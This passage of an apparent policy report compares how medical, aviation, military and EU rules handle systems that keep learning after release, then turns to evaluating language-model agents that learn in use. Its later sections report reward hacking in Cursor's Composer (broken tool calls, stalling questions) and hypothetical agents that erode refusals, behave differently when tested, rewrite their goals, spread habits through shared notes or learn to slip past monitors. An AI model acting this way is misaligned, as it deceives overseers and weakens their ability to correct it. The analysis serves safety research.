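The FDA accepted such plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020, it authorized Caption Guidance, software that tells a user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a good picture of the heart. In its January 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA pointed out that the manufacturer had used a change control plan. The regulation for this type of device, 21 CFR 892.2100, requires a protocol that states the size at which a future change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer must also specify the measures,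 acceptance criteria and methods of analysis for changes within the protocol's scope.

Narang and colleagues reported the main trial in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2021. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each used the software to scan 30 patients. In 237 of the 240 patients, the images were good enough for experts to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to retrain the software on scans of patients with severe obesity, whose hearts are harder to image. The description would name this change and keep the device's intended use the same. The protocol might require a new trial with 240 patients, as many as in the first, and 95% confidence that at least 95% of scans are usable. The original version would pass, since it failed in only three patients. A new version could fail in at most six. Seven failures would be too many, even though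 97% of patients would have usable images, because a version with a true rate of only 95% would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and the protocol allows no more than 5%.

The impact assessment would have to consider whether improving images of one group might worsen images of another. If so, the protocol should set a minimum for each group, which would require more patients. If the new version failed, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The plan also would not cover changing the software to diagnose heart failure instead of guiding the probe, because that would be a new intended use.

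The rules allow automatic updates. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to state whether software or people will implement each change, and whether every device will receive the same change or devices at different sites may diverge. A device that learns at one hospital is therefore eligible in principle. However, the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A plan could let a device retrain overnight and install the new version if it passes a stated test, but a reviewer would be unable to assess a plan to "learn from whatever happens" because it doesn't specify the changes.

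Continuous learning within a plan is therefore legal but hard to arrange. The device would need a steady supply of fresh cases and reliable labels for its test cases, and confirming a diagnosis can take weeks. When the FDA first proposed this approach in a 2019 discussion paper, the AI devices it had authorized were typically "locked", meaning they did not keep learning.

Section 515C also limits how far quality can drift from one product to the next. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They may compare it only with the version of that device the FDA reviewed, not with a later version changed under a plan. This keeps small losses in quality from accumulating across products. Within a single product, the protocol has to prevent that accumulation, for example by comparing every update with the original.

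### Aviation approves models that have stopped learning

Civil aviation has no comparable plan for a model that learns in flight. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for frozen networks, although it still needs new methods for showing compliance. For systems that keep learning, the FAA thinks the regulations themselves may have to change. It mentions active performance monitoring and recurrent certification as possibilities.

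Recurrent certification of a neural network would probably have to be far more extensive than the periodic checks that airline pilots take. The FAA warns against treating AI as if it were human. Software can perform the same task as a pilot and still fail in very different ways. An examiner who watches a pilot handle one engine failure can infer a good deal about how that pilot would handle a slightly different one, but the same inference is much less safe for a neural network.

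The FAA also holds the designer responsible for what an AI system does, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. If the system learns in flight, the designer is responsible for behavior that came from data the designer never saw. The FAA is concerned that the system could learn something inaccurate, or something true only of unusual conditions, and become less safe than the approved version.

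For now, the FAA recommends gaining experience where failures matter less, such as on experimental aircraft and small drones. On larger aircraft, developers could begin with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. The FAA works out the requirements for individual projects in issue papers, because it doubts that one kind of evidence will suit every use of AI.

Even frozen networks lack a complete set of standards. In 2018, Congress told the FAA to plan research on certifying new technologies. The resulting *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* found that existing software assurance practices have no requirements for the parts of a system that learn from data.

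The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction more explicitly. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal rules on AI trustworthiness that build on this guidance.

The first edition of the industry's joint standard also covers only models trained offline. SAE International, a US-based engineering society, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have been developing the standard under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. It describes a process for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. A manufacturer could use it to justify a frozen network for detecting runways, but not one that keeps adjusting its weights on every landing.

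### NASA's flights with a learning controller

In the mid-2000s, NASA showed that a neural network could learn in flight, using a piloted NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. NASA wanted to find out whether such a network could help a pilot control an aircraft after damage or a mechanical failure.

The controller worked in three steps:

1. A reference model calculated how an undamaged aircraft should respond to the pilot's commands.
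2. A conventional control law calculated the movements of the control surfaces that should produce this response.
3. The network compared the actual response with the desired one and added a correction, adjusting its weights during the flight to reduce the remaining error.

The engineers simulated failures in software. In one test, they locked one stabilator, a movable horizontal tail surface, in place. The two stabilators normally move together to pitch the aircraft, so with only one moving, a command to pitch also makes the aircraft roll. In another test, they made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded.

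John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported on the locked stabilator in 2007. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, both with and without the learning switched on. Learning generally improved the pitch response, but it also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses get out of step and the aircraft rocks from side to side.

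That is a mixed result for a controller meant to make a damaged aircraft easier to fly. It is also hard to predict by testing the controller alone, because the pilot adapts to the aircraft too. NASA could accept the risk in research flights because a limiter restrained the network's corrections and the aircraft could return to its ordinary controls, an arrangement similar to run-time assurance. Permission to do this with test pilots is little evidence of whether an airline could do it with passengers.

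According to Jacklin's 2008 paper on certifying adaptive flight control, there was no agreed certification plan for such software. Engineers also had no adequate tools for showing that the learning would be stable and converge, and no accepted measures of how well an adaptive controller performs outside normal flight conditions.

A simple controller shows why convergence is difficult. Suppose it adds half of the remaining error to its correction at every step, and each unit of correction removes *b* units of error. Every step then multiplies the error by 1 − *b*/2. The force from a control surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so *b* does too. If *b* is 1 at the design speed, an initial error of 8 falls to 4, then 2, then 1 at that speed.

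| Speed, relative to design speed | *b* | Error after one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | −17 | 36 | −77 |

At one and a half times the design speed, the controller does better than at the design speed. At twice the design speed, the error never shrinks, and beyond that it grows. An engineer can prove that this controller converges for any *b* between 0 and 4 and restrict its use to speeds in that range. But damage can also change *b*, and a controller for damaged aircraft has to work when nobody knows the damage in advance. No such range is as easy to calculate for a network that adjusts many weights at once while a pilot reacts to it.

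### Weapons and the duty to retest

The Pentagon expects weapons to change after approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn in use, so its general rules for changes apply to updates made through learning.

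After a weapon's initial operational test, those rules become stricter as the change gets larger:

- For any change to the system, testers check that critical safety features have not degraded. They use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states.
- If there is a new or revised operating state, they may have to test the system's behavior in that state.
- If the change affects how the system moves between states, they may have to repeat the operational test for the whole system.
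- If an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, the weapon needs a new senior review.

Three senior officials carry out that review, once before formal development and again before fielding. Suppose an armed drone has four states: searching, tracking, waiting for an operator's confirmation, and attacking. An update that makes it track trucks more accurately might need only the automated safety tests. If another update lets the drone go directly from tracking to attacking, it changes the moves between states and removes the operator from the decision. The drone would then need much more testing, and probably a new senior review.

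Engineers can list the states of a conventional program and the permitted moves between them, but a neural network's learned behavior may not come with such a list. Testers would then have to find new states by observing the system, and could miss one that appears only in rare conditions. A designer can avoid part of this problem by keeping the state logic in ordinary code and letting only the tracking component learn.

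Learning could also move a weapon from one of the two categories to the other. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The directive is unclear about whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that used to belong to the formation. If a drone also learns in the field what counts as part of the formation, the operator's original choice restricts it even less.

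Some weapons do not need the senior review, including systems that defend bases or ships with people aboard against sudden attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at materiel. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The retesting rules still apply in both cases. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so the main rules for a learning drone without weapons would be the airworthiness rules for its configuration.

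The directive does not forbid learning in the field, but its procedure is hard to apply to a weapon that changes during a mission, when nobody is there to test it. The developer would have to show beforehand that the original tests cover everything the weapon might learn. The directive does provide for rapid changes by people, since officials must verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

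Under the Pentagon's test guidance, testing also continues after fielding. The department issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing in February 2025.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July. Anyone who plans to field a weapon should check whether a new edition has replaced the 2023 rules.

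The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that retrains a model and sends out the new version clearly needs approval. It is less clear whether a supplier needs approval when the model changes itself, because the supplier designed the learning process but does nothing at the moment of the change. A cautious contract would require approval of the learning process and a report of each resulting version.

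The White House also gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security, including methods for sustaining high-security systems after delivery. Some of the methods may remain classified, so a supplier may have to meet standards that outside researchers cannot examine.

### The European Union exempts planned changes

The EU's AI Act deals with continued learning more directly than any of the US texts. Its definition of an AI system mentions that a system may adapt after deployment. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

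Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this description to also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

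This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that the FDA reviews the plan before authorizing the device. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and education do their own assessments, so nobody outside the company has to approve the planned changes. Certain biometric systems, and products that already need an independent assessment under other EU laws, get more outside scrutiny. For other systems, an authority might not read the plan until something has gone wrong.

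The Act also leaves open how specifically a provider must describe a planned change. A provider might write that a hiring tool's accuracy will stay between 85% and 95% while it learns from new applications. This limits the tool's accuracy but allows almost any change in how it treats individual applicants. A stricter reading would require the provider to describe the kinds of data the tool may learn from and the tests that each update must pass. The stricter reading seems more consistent with Annex IV, since an accuracy target does not show how the provider will meet it.

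Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence the data it later receives. They must also take suitable measures against any of these feedback loops that remain.

For example, a hiring tool might estimate that only 10% of applicants from a certain college would do well in a job, when the true figure is 50%. If the tool recommends only applicants with an estimated chance above 30%, the employer never hires anyone from that college. After 1,000 hires, the tool has no new evidence about these applicants, and its estimate is still 10%. The employer could get that evidence by hiring 20 of them at random, since about ten would do well, rather than the two that the tool's estimate implies. The feedback loop is a form of the auto-induced shift that Chan described, and more training on the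 same stream of data would not correct it.

The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2, 2026, and AI in products covered by other EU safety laws to comply from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On that timetable, the provisions on continued learning are not yet binding in December 2026, and there is no record yet of how authorities interpret them.

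The EU AI Act excludes military systems and applies to civil aircraft mainly through EASA's rules, so although it permits continued learning, it doesn't provide a way to approve systems that learn in flight. A warehouse robot that keeps learning would also have to satisfy the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. That regulation requires an independent assessment when a machine's safety depends on components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

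### Who has to prove that a change is safe

In all four fields, the burden of proof falls first on whoever develops or deploys the system. The fields differ mainly in whether the proof can cover future versions and who examines it.

| Field | Learning in operation | Updates by the developer | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Allowed within a specific, authorized plan | Planned changes need no new application | The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer tests each change |
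| US civil aviation | No established route to approval | Each version goes through safety assurance | The FAA, using the designer's evidence |
| EU civil aviation | Outside EASA's guidance | Developers retrain offline and freeze the model for approval | EASA, using the applicant's evidence |
| US autonomous weapons | No separate rule, so the rules for changes apply | Testing after changes, and a new senior review for large ones | The military service and Pentagon testers, with three senior officials for the review |
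| High-risk AI in the EU | Allowed, with measures against feedback loops | Changes outside the original plan may need a new assessment | Often the provider itself |

Medical regulators and the AI Act allow a system to change within limits. Civil aviation regulators in effect require it to be frozen, and the Pentagon allows change but requires tests that are hard to run during a mission.

It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers because they have the training data, the old versions and the records of failed updates, and an authority usually has none of these. If the authority had to prove a new version dangerous, a fleet that learns every night would replace most versions before anyone had examined them.

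### Whether freezing blocks safety improvements

Collins Aerospace, which led a team in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, makes the main complaint against these rules, which is that requiring complete verification before operation will delay or prevent the use of crucial safety functions in both military and civil aircraft. HRL made a related complaint that waiting several weeks for each update to a self-driving car is unacceptable.

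Much of the delay comes from paperwork and scheduling, and a plan approved in advance can remove that part without removing the tests. In the earlier example, the warehouse robot missed about one person in the new vests each day. If a new application takes three weeks, the robot misses about 21 people. If an authorized plan lets the operator install the update after a three-day test, the robot misses about three.

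Skipping the test as well would save those three but expose everyone else to a bad update. Suppose a good update prevents 0.95 misses a day, and a bad one does the same but also makes the robot fail in an extra 1% of its 950 other daily encounters, which adds 9.5 misses a day. If one update in ten is bad, the average benefit is zero. Before skipping the test, the operator would need good evidence that fewer than one in ten updates are bad. Gao and colleagues found that nearly half of the updates accepted under a simple higher-score rule were not improvements. Few of those would have been as harmful as the bad update described here, but the finding is a poor basis for trusting untested updates.

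The complaint is much stronger for an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail. No test can take place in the few seconds available, and a frozen controller can handle only the kinds of damage its designers considered. A learning controller does not have to be very good to be worth having if the alternative is an aircraft that nobody can fly. By that standard, the oscillation in NASA's tests may have been acceptable.

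But the controller is also on board during normal flights. Suppose severe damage occurs once in ten million flights, and learning reduces the chance of a crash from 80% to 50% in those cases. That would prevent three crashes in 100 million flights. Now suppose a faulty sensor wrongly switches the learning on once in a million flights, and one in twenty of those flights crashes as a result. That would cause five crashes in the same number of flights, so the aircraft would be safer without the learning controller. The controller would reduce crashes overall only if false activations were rarer than about one in 1.7 million flights.

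These figures are invented, but they show that a manufacturer would have to establish the false-activation rate, the risk during a false activation and the benefit after real damage. Engineers can measure the false-activation rate by running the learning controller for a long time while it is disconnected from the control surfaces. The other two are harder to measure because nobody can damage many real aircraft as a test, and simulations of damage may be wrong. NASA's flights are valuable partly because they exposed a problem while a real pilot was flying a real aircraft.

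The authorities' caution still causes harm that they are badly placed to see. Investigators will probably trace a crash caused by an approved update, but nobody may ever connect a crash to the delayed update that would have prevented it. An authority could partly correct for this by asking developers to estimate the harm from waiting and report it alongside the update's risks. The FDA's impact assessment is a natural place for this estimate because it already weighs a change's benefits against its risks.

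Plans approved in advance are less useful for the kind of learning DARPA wanted. A manufacturer can plan for new patients, ultrasound probes or vests once it knows they are coming. But L2M was supposed to produce machines that could cope with situations nobody had foreseen, and a manufacturer cannot give reviewers a specific description of those.

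## Evaluating language-model agents that learn in use

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and to software that lets it work through many steps on its own. These agents constantly encounter situations that nobody planned for, because people can ask them for almost anything. Many already learn from use, mostly without changing their weights.

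### Three places to store what an agent learns

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the system keeps what it has learned:

1. Within a session, earlier messages and results stay in the context window, the text that the model reads before each reply. This learning disappears when the session ends.
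2. In an external store, the agent saves notes, records or "skills" (written procedures for particular jobs) and reads them in later sessions. Several agents can share one store.
3. In the parameters, further training on the agent's experience changes the weights.

The first two levels change behavior while the weights stay frozen. Suppose a company's agent pays invoices after matching each one to a purchase order. One supplier's invoices always match, so the agent writes itself a note to skip the check for that supplier. A month later, it pays a forged invoice in that supplier's name. The note was an update to the agent, but comparing its weights with those of the tested version would show no difference.

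The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) counts only changes to the weights as continual learning and treats memory as looking something up. The distinction matters in practice because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. But the broader definition is more useful for deciding whether old test results still apply, as the invoice agent shows.

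Learning within a session and learning through stored memory are in wide commercial use in late 2026. ChatGPT and Claude can carry memories between sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes built-in routines for memory and skills in Anthropic's office-work agent Claude Cowork and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

Learning by updating a model's weights is still mostly a research topic, but it has reached at least one product. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has described training its Composer model on real users' interactions and producing a new version every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. Composer is strictly a series of frozen systems, but an assessor who needs a week to test one version would finish long after users had moved on to another.

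### Behavior as a trajectory

A frozen model without memory gives every user the same answer probabilities for the same question. Once an agent learns, its answer to a question *x* also depends on its internal state *z*, which includes its notes, its recent conversation and its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the probabilities as *p*(answer | *z*, *x*). Two copies of the same agent can therefore answer the same question differently within hours of release.

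An agent's internal state is far too large to assess directly, so the proposal is to summarize it in a *behavioral profile*. The profile covers capabilities, such as how well the agent plans, and propensities, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. As the agent learns, its profile changes, and the series of profiles is its trajectory. Before release, evaluators would find out which profiles an agent can reach and how likely each one is. After release, they would forecast each agent's trajectory.

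For the first job, they propose a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of an agent go through long series of sessions:

1. Evaluators supply the inputs from a script, simulate users who react to the agent's answers, or let the agent choose what to do next.
2. The agent gets feedback and learns from it by whatever mechanisms it normally uses.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend learning and measure the agent's capabilities and propensities.
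4. The resulting records serve as training data for a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts an agent's future profile from its current state and upcoming inputs.

The third step closely resembles the evaluation blocks in DARPA's program, and running many copies resembles its repeated lifetimes. Suspending learning is easy for an agent that learns only through notes, because the evaluators can copy the notes, test the agent with the copy and then discard the copy.

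The program's evaluators chose the tasks and their order, whereas a language-model agent's answers influence what its user asks next. The program also scored task performance but not harm, while a behavioral profile would include refusals and honesty. Finally, a language model may detect that it is being tested, which was not a concern with the program's simulated cars. If it behaves more carefully during tests, even a long series of sandbox sessions would overstate how well it behaves in use.

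Pacchiardi and colleagues do not report a trial of their proposal. Their main precedent for a predictive monitor is work by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behavior changes as evidence accumulates within a session.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Average performance can follow a very regular curve. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team let five models work on 134 tasks for up to 12 hours each. The average score after *t* hours closely fitted

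*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^β)

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling was 0.55, the midpoint 0.8 hours and β 0.93, so the formula gives about 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after twelve. The fit accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in every model's average.

This is encouraging for forecasts of capability, but averaging over many tasks smooths out sudden changes in any one of them. A close fit to past data is also easier to get than an accurate forecast. An average over 134 tasks is of little use to an assessor who needs to know whether the invoice agent will stop checking invoices next month.

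Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles to forecasting individual agents. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. Suppose two copies of an agent differ by 0.01 on some scale and each update multiplies the difference by 1.1. After 50 updates, they differ by about 1.2. With a multiplier of 0.9, the difference would instead shrink to about 0.00005.

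The other obstacle is that an agent may settle into any of several self-reinforcing patterns, which mathematicians call attractors. For example, an agent might note that its user likes short answers and then give only short ones. The user never sees a long answer and so never asks for another, and the agent keeps the note. If sandbox runs all start in similar ways, they could all end in the same harmless pattern, and testers would learn nothing about the others.

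No number of good runs can rule out either problem, though a single example can prove that it exists. As with simulated lifetimes, 300 sandbox histories without a bad ending would only put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of bad endings. For a product with a million users, that still allows nearly 10,000 bad outcomes. The bound also assumes that the simulated users are a fair sample of real ones, and attackers are certainly not a fair sample.

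Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict, such as ones whose updates shrink differences between copies, as in the example with 0.9. Developers could also stop an agent from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or have a monitor pause or reverse learning when the forecasts start to fail. The certified limits on weights described earlier serve a similar purpose, though so far only for small networks or single layers.

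### Measuring what experience adds

An agent can score well because it has learned on the job or because it was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before every problem. The difference between the two scores is the *gain*:

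gain = score with experience − score without it

In one of the six tasks used by Asawa and colleagues, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction of those queries it does not use. Suppose it needs 12 queries for a question without memory and 3 with memory. The scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so the gain is 0.6. To compare tasks, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement. If a perfect score is 1, that gives 0.6 / (1 − 0.2), or 75%.

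Forward transfer, one of the DARPA program's measures, divides by the earlier score, so a low starting score can inflate it. Normalized gain can exaggerate progress when the starting score is high. An agent that improves from 0.98 to 0.99 has made 50% of the possible improvement, although its score has barely changed. This is one reason Asawa and colleagues chose tasks that leave plenty to learn.

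The study tested several memory methods. The simplest kept the entire history in the model's context window. Others kept a notepad, retrieved selected memories automatically (Mem0) or maintained a "playbook" of lessons (ACE). Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, summarize their history when it gets too long. The table gives normalized gain averaged over the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

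| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
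| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results support this only for the notepads and ACE. Mem0 matched the full history on gain, and Claude Code's result was too close to the full history's to tell them apart. A longer test might favor the memory systems, because a full history eventually outgrows the context window.

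They also split gain into stability and plasticity by changing the environment partway through each task. In the database task, for example, a migration renames tables and makes some old knowledge wrong. Gain on the first problem after a change measures how well old knowledge carries over, and gain on later problems measures how well the agent adapts. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability by this measure, so their gains came mostly from repeated practice under the same conditions.

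These results date from June 2026, and newer models learn better. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, agents play an obscure board game ten times while taking notes, and only the better of the last two playthroughs counts. Epoch AI then subtracts the same model's score from a run of only two playthroughs. In July 2026, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives in the ten-playthrough run than in the two-playthrough run, and other leading models completed two or three more.

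*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 professional jobs of five levels each, and failing a level ends the job. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels. Giving agents feedback on a failed attempt and one chance to revise raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. The agents kept their memories with and without this help, so the increase reflects the value of feedback and a second try rather than of memory.

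Help during a test can also look like learning. *AhaBench* (2026) holds a later test fixed and varies the experience before it. Experience clearly helped Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained 12.57 points, but every model lost much of its improvement once the hints were removed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that real-world outcomes and user corrections are stronger evidence of learning than an agent's own reflections, which it may store and later retrieve as if they were facts.

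Gain does not measure safety either. The invoice agent's note would count as gain on most efficiency tests, because it saves a step and nearly every invoice is genuine. To measure safety, an evaluator would have to include forged invoices and score them separately. The benchmark by Asawa and colleagues also included no systems that learn by changing their weights. The best evidence on what such systems might lose comes from fine-tuning.

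### Safety lost one dataset at a time

Several studies have found that a single round of fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of several rounds by training three models on four datasets in sequence: general instructions (Dolly), school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2). After each round, they tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests from AdvBench.

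Their remedy was to leave out some of the training examples. An example's gradient shows how strongly that example alone would push the weights, and in which direction. Bach and colleagues suspected that the examples with the largest gradients do the most harm to safety. For each batch of training data, their method works as follows:

1. It calculates the model's error on every example and drops those with unusually high or low errors, which leaves about 68%.
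2. It calculates the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. It trains on the examples closest to the median size, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four rounds.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
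| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA, separate directions for each task | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium gradients only | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

In a separate experiment, the first two models had complied with only 2.1% and 3.2% of such requests before fine-tuning. So even with the best method in the table, the models lost a good deal of safety. Some of that method's advantage may come from training on less data, since choosing examples at random helped too.

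Elastic weight consolidation, the standard defense against forgetting, was much less reliable. Bach and colleagues write that it made LLaMA less safe, although their AdvBench figures show a slight improvement. On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, 31.0% of attacks succeeded after elastic weight consolidation, compared with 27.8% after ordinary training and 5.0% after training on medium gradients. Evidently, a method that preserves skill at earlier tasks does not necessarily preserve refusals.

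Their explanation is that large gradients come from examples whose answers look very different from what the model would write. Many of these examples are questions with one-word answers, while a model with safety training tends to reply at length. Training the model strongly against that style may undo other things it learned at the same time. In the experiment with Dolly alone, models trained on the largest gradients ended up closer to their state before safety training. Scaling down large gradients helped very little, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of each step.

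Training on the examples with the smallest gradients reduced the rate of successful attacks further, to 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0% on the three models, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. This trade-off is another example of the stability-plasticity dilemma, with safety as the skill to preserve. Selecting the examples also takes 51% more computation.

These are strong results on small models, but they varied widely. LLaMA's average of 18.3% had a standard deviation of 17.3, mostly because safety varied between rounds. An assessor would care about the worst round. All four datasets were harmless, so the experiment did not test whether the method would catch examples an attacker had planted. The models also learned from prepared datasets rather than from their own users.

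### When users supply the training data

During ordinary training, a developer can inspect the data, remove tasks that reward bad behavior and add examples of good behavior. An agent that learns in use is trained on whatever work it is given, much of which may reward bad behavior. If a company rewards a support agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

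Something similar has happened in Composer, a commercial product from Cursor. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Cursor found that Composer was learning to issue broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both faults are small, but they show that learning from real users can reward behavior nobody wanted.

Lessons can also change behavior they were not meant to affect. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to bring up goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. That happened in the developer's own training, where someone could find it before the next release. With millions of separately trained agents, an odd habit might affect only a few users and go unnoticed for a long time.

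The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a hypothetical assistant called CodeBot, which learns from user satisfaction, might change in risky ways without anyone attacking it. In one scenario, 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. CodeBot satisfies them by complying, and it learns to comply with the other five people's requests as well. In another scenario, CodeBot picks up knowledge of software attacks from the security researchers it helps. It might also learn to recognize evaluations and behave more cautiously in them.

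These scenarios are conjecture, but the experiments by Bach and colleagues make it fairly believable that refusals could erode in agents that learn by updating their weights. There is less evidence about agents that learn by keeping notes.

### Agents that revise their own goals

A more speculative worry is that an agent might change its goals by thinking about them. On a long project, a capable agent has to check whether each intermediate goal is still worth pursuing. The same habit could lead it to question its top-level instructions, especially when two of them conflict. Until recently, any conclusion it reached would have been lost when the session ended. With lasting memory, later sessions can start from that conclusion and take it further.

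For example, a developer might train an agent to be honest, to help its users and to avoid causing distress. The agent could conclude that all three are really ways of making people happy, and write that down. In a later session, it might tell a comforting lie, because the new principle permits lies that the original list did not. Some such revisions could be improvements, as they sometimes are in people, but a developer could not count on that.

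Researchers disagree about how likely this is. An agent may think hard about methods without questioning its main goals, or its original training may be strong enough to keep those goals in place if it does question them. Researchers could help settle the matter by training a model to hold two conflicting goals, giving it lasting memory, putting it in situations where both goals apply, and recording how its stated goals and choices change.

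### Habits that spread through shared memory

Shared memory could spread one agent's habits to many others. If fifty agents read the same notes file and one writes a note to skip a check, the other forty-nine may skip it too. Coding agents working on the same project already share instruction files like this. Shared weight updates could spread habits just as widely, but people couldn't read them the way they can read a notes file.

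Some traits may also spread more easily than others. Unlike an indifferent agent, one with the goal of influencing future agents has a reason to write notes that will do so. Over many rounds of writing and reading, these notes could accumulate, even if such agents were rare at the start.

The writer Adele Lopez has documented chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts that others could use to recreate the same persona. This is the closest thing to evidence that goals will spread among agents at work, but it shows only that a persona can spread between conversations with people's help.

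The danger depends largely on whether people can read what the agents have learned and whether there is a limit on how far what they learn can change them. If an agent keeps its notes in a text file, an operator can search for worrying ones and delete them. But text is easy to copy, so an agent trying to reproduce itself elsewhere might need only its notes and access to a similar model.

Learning could weaken run-time monitors too. If an agent remembers which of its actions a monitor blocked, it may learn to phrase the same action in a way that gets through. Operators could try to prevent this by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the agent's memory and training data, though the agent might still infer them from what happens next.

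### Correcting faults after release

The same mechanisms could make agents safer. When an agent makes a mistake that testing missed, its developer could correct it within hours instead of waiting for the next model. Through a shared store, the correction would reach all fifty agents as quickly as the bad note did. Monitors can also inspect readable notes as well as the agent's actions. An agent with a full record of its work might explain its decisions more accurately, if it is honest.

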